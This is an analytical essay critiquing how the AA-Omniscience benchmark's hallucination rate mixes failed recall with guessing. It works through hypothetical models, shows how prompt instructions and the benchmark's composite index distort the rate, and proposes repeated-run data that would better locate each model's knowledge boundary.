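Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, states that the rate "measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the required knowledge". TechRadar's correction similarly describes the questions behind the 91% as those where the right reply was "I don't know". Both descriptions would be accurate if models answered every question inside their epistemic boundary correctly and never guessed correctly outside it.

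Models A and B show what happens when these conditions fail. Each faced 40 questions outside its boundary. A answered 30 of them (75%) and B answered 4 (10%), but their hallucination rates are 73% and 46%. The rate ranks the two models in the right order, which the error rate can't do, but it greatly exaggerates B's tendency to make things up, because 28 of B's 32 errors concern facts it has learned and the formula counts those as guesses too.

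The figure for A is close partly because two inaccuracies in it offset each other. The numerator wrongly includes A's six errors inside the boundary and wrongly omits its four lucky guesses. If those four guesses had been wrong, A's hallucination rate would have risen to 75%, even though A would have behaved the same way.

Nobody has published an estimate of how many errors on AA-Omniscience fall inside the boundary. The answer "1.5" for version 1.5.0 is probably one such error. On WikiProfile, GPT-5 had stored most of the facts it failed to recall, but those facts were relatively prominent. AA-Omniscience asks about specialised details, so missing knowledge probably explains a larger share of the errors there. Lucky guesses should be rare because most answers are exact names, dates or numbers. But a guess has a fair chance of being right when the answer is a small whole number, as in a question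 about how many arteries cross the pelvic brim.

The hallucination rate has one advantage over an error rate, which is that easy questions don't lower it. If we added 100 questions that A and B both answered correctly, their error rates would halve to 16%, but their hallucination rates would still be 73% and 46%. Similarly, removing questions that a model always got right, as Artificial Analysis did for version 1.1, lowers that model's accuracy without changing its hallucination rate.

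### Each model gets a different test

Because the rate leaves out correct answers, it covers a different set of questions for each model. It covered 46% of the questions for Gemini 3 Pro and 84% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The questions that a well-informed model doesn't answer correctly may more often be on subjects it knows a lot about, where it has less reason to notice that a detail is missing. A higher rate might then reflect harder decisions about when to abstain rather than a greater willingness to guess.

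Learning more can even raise the rate. Suppose Model A learned the answers to the ten outside questions on which it had abstained. It would still make 32 errors, but it would now fail to answer only 34 questions correctly, so its hallucination rate would rise from 73% to 94%. Its index would rise from 24 to 34, which better reflects the improvement.

This affects a published ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The index is a composite score out of 100 that gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate. With 79% of answers right and 12% wrong, Fable 5.2 earns 7.9 points for accuracy and 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 2.14 for its hallucination rate, or 10.04 in total. If it learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all ones where it had previously abstained, it would earn 8.0 + 5 × (1 − 12/20) = 10.0. Its score would fall by 0.04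 points even though it had more knowledge and made no additional errors.

Faulty questions also have a larger effect on the scores of strong models. If 3% of the gold answers were wrong and Fable 5.2 gave the true answer each time, those questions would account for a quarter of its apparent errors. Regrading them would lower its hallucination rate from 57% to 50%. For a model with 16% accuracy, the same number of faulty questions would make little difference.

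### The effect of the instructions

A model's hallucination rate depends heavily on how strongly the prompt encourages it to abstain. Applied to the OpenAI experiments on SimpleQA described earlier, the AA-Omniscience formula would give GPT-5-mini a hallucination rate of 25% when the prompt stated no scoring rule and 98% when it told the model always to guess, even though the instruction could not have changed what the model had learned.

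Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions about abstaining, but the prompt doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that is 60% sure should answer to maximise its index, but one that applies the advice about wrong answers more strictly might reasonably decline. The rate therefore also reflects how each model interprets "better" in that advice. The prompt also asks for the answer alone, which discourages hedging and gives a model little opportunity to show the faithful uncertainty that Yona and colleagues recommend.

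### What the benchmark's authors say

Jackson and colleagues say they judge answers against authoritative sources because they want to help people choose a model for real work. They contrast this with *HalluLens*, which defines hallucination relative to the training data or the prompt. They did not set out to measure an epistemic boundary, and their approach is sensible for choosing a model, because a lawyer who receives the wrong case name is equally misled whether the model never learned the right name or failed to recall it.

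AA-Omniscience also presents the index, rather than the hallucination rate, as its main measure. The paper acknowledges that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models tested. The most cautious model tested declined 58% of the questions. The paper suggests that a future version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. A model that got half of the questions right and half wrong would then score 25 instead of 0. Under that rule, Model B would score 14 instead of −2 and would rank above a model that never answered.

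Under the softer penalty, answering would score better on average than abstaining once confidence exceeded one third, instead of one half. The change would not help separate missing knowledge from failed recall, because the grades would stay the same.

### Data that would locate the boundary

To turn the rate into a boundary measure, a tester would need separate evidence of whether each model knows the answer to each question. The measure would then be

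answers given to questions outside the boundary, right or wrong / all questions outside the boundary

Some of the evidence may already exist, because Jackson and colleagues ran the whole evaluation ten times on a sample of models to check that the index was stable. Those runs should contain ten responses to each question, more than the eight that Aijaz and colleagues used to label facts as known, weak or unknown. Answers that were right in only one of the ten runs might be lucky guesses, and wrong answers to questions the model usually got right would be errors inside the boundary.

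Repetition alone would not be enough, because the prompt invites abstention and a model may decline a question it could answer. Running the questions again with instructions to always answer would show how often this happens. Because the questions come from known documents, a tester could also adapt the encoding prompts from WikiProfile to check whether a model had stored the answer. Eight answers to each of 3,000 questions would total 24,000 per model, whereas Aijaz and colleagues collected more than 12 million from each model they studied.

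To help compare models, Artificial Analysis could also publish each model's grade on every question without revealing the questions. Anyone could then compare two models on the questions that neither got right. If one model gained knowledge, this set of questions would change for both models, not only for that one. With labels showing which questions fall outside each model's boundary, the comparison could cover only questions outside both boundaries, including any that the models guessed correctly.
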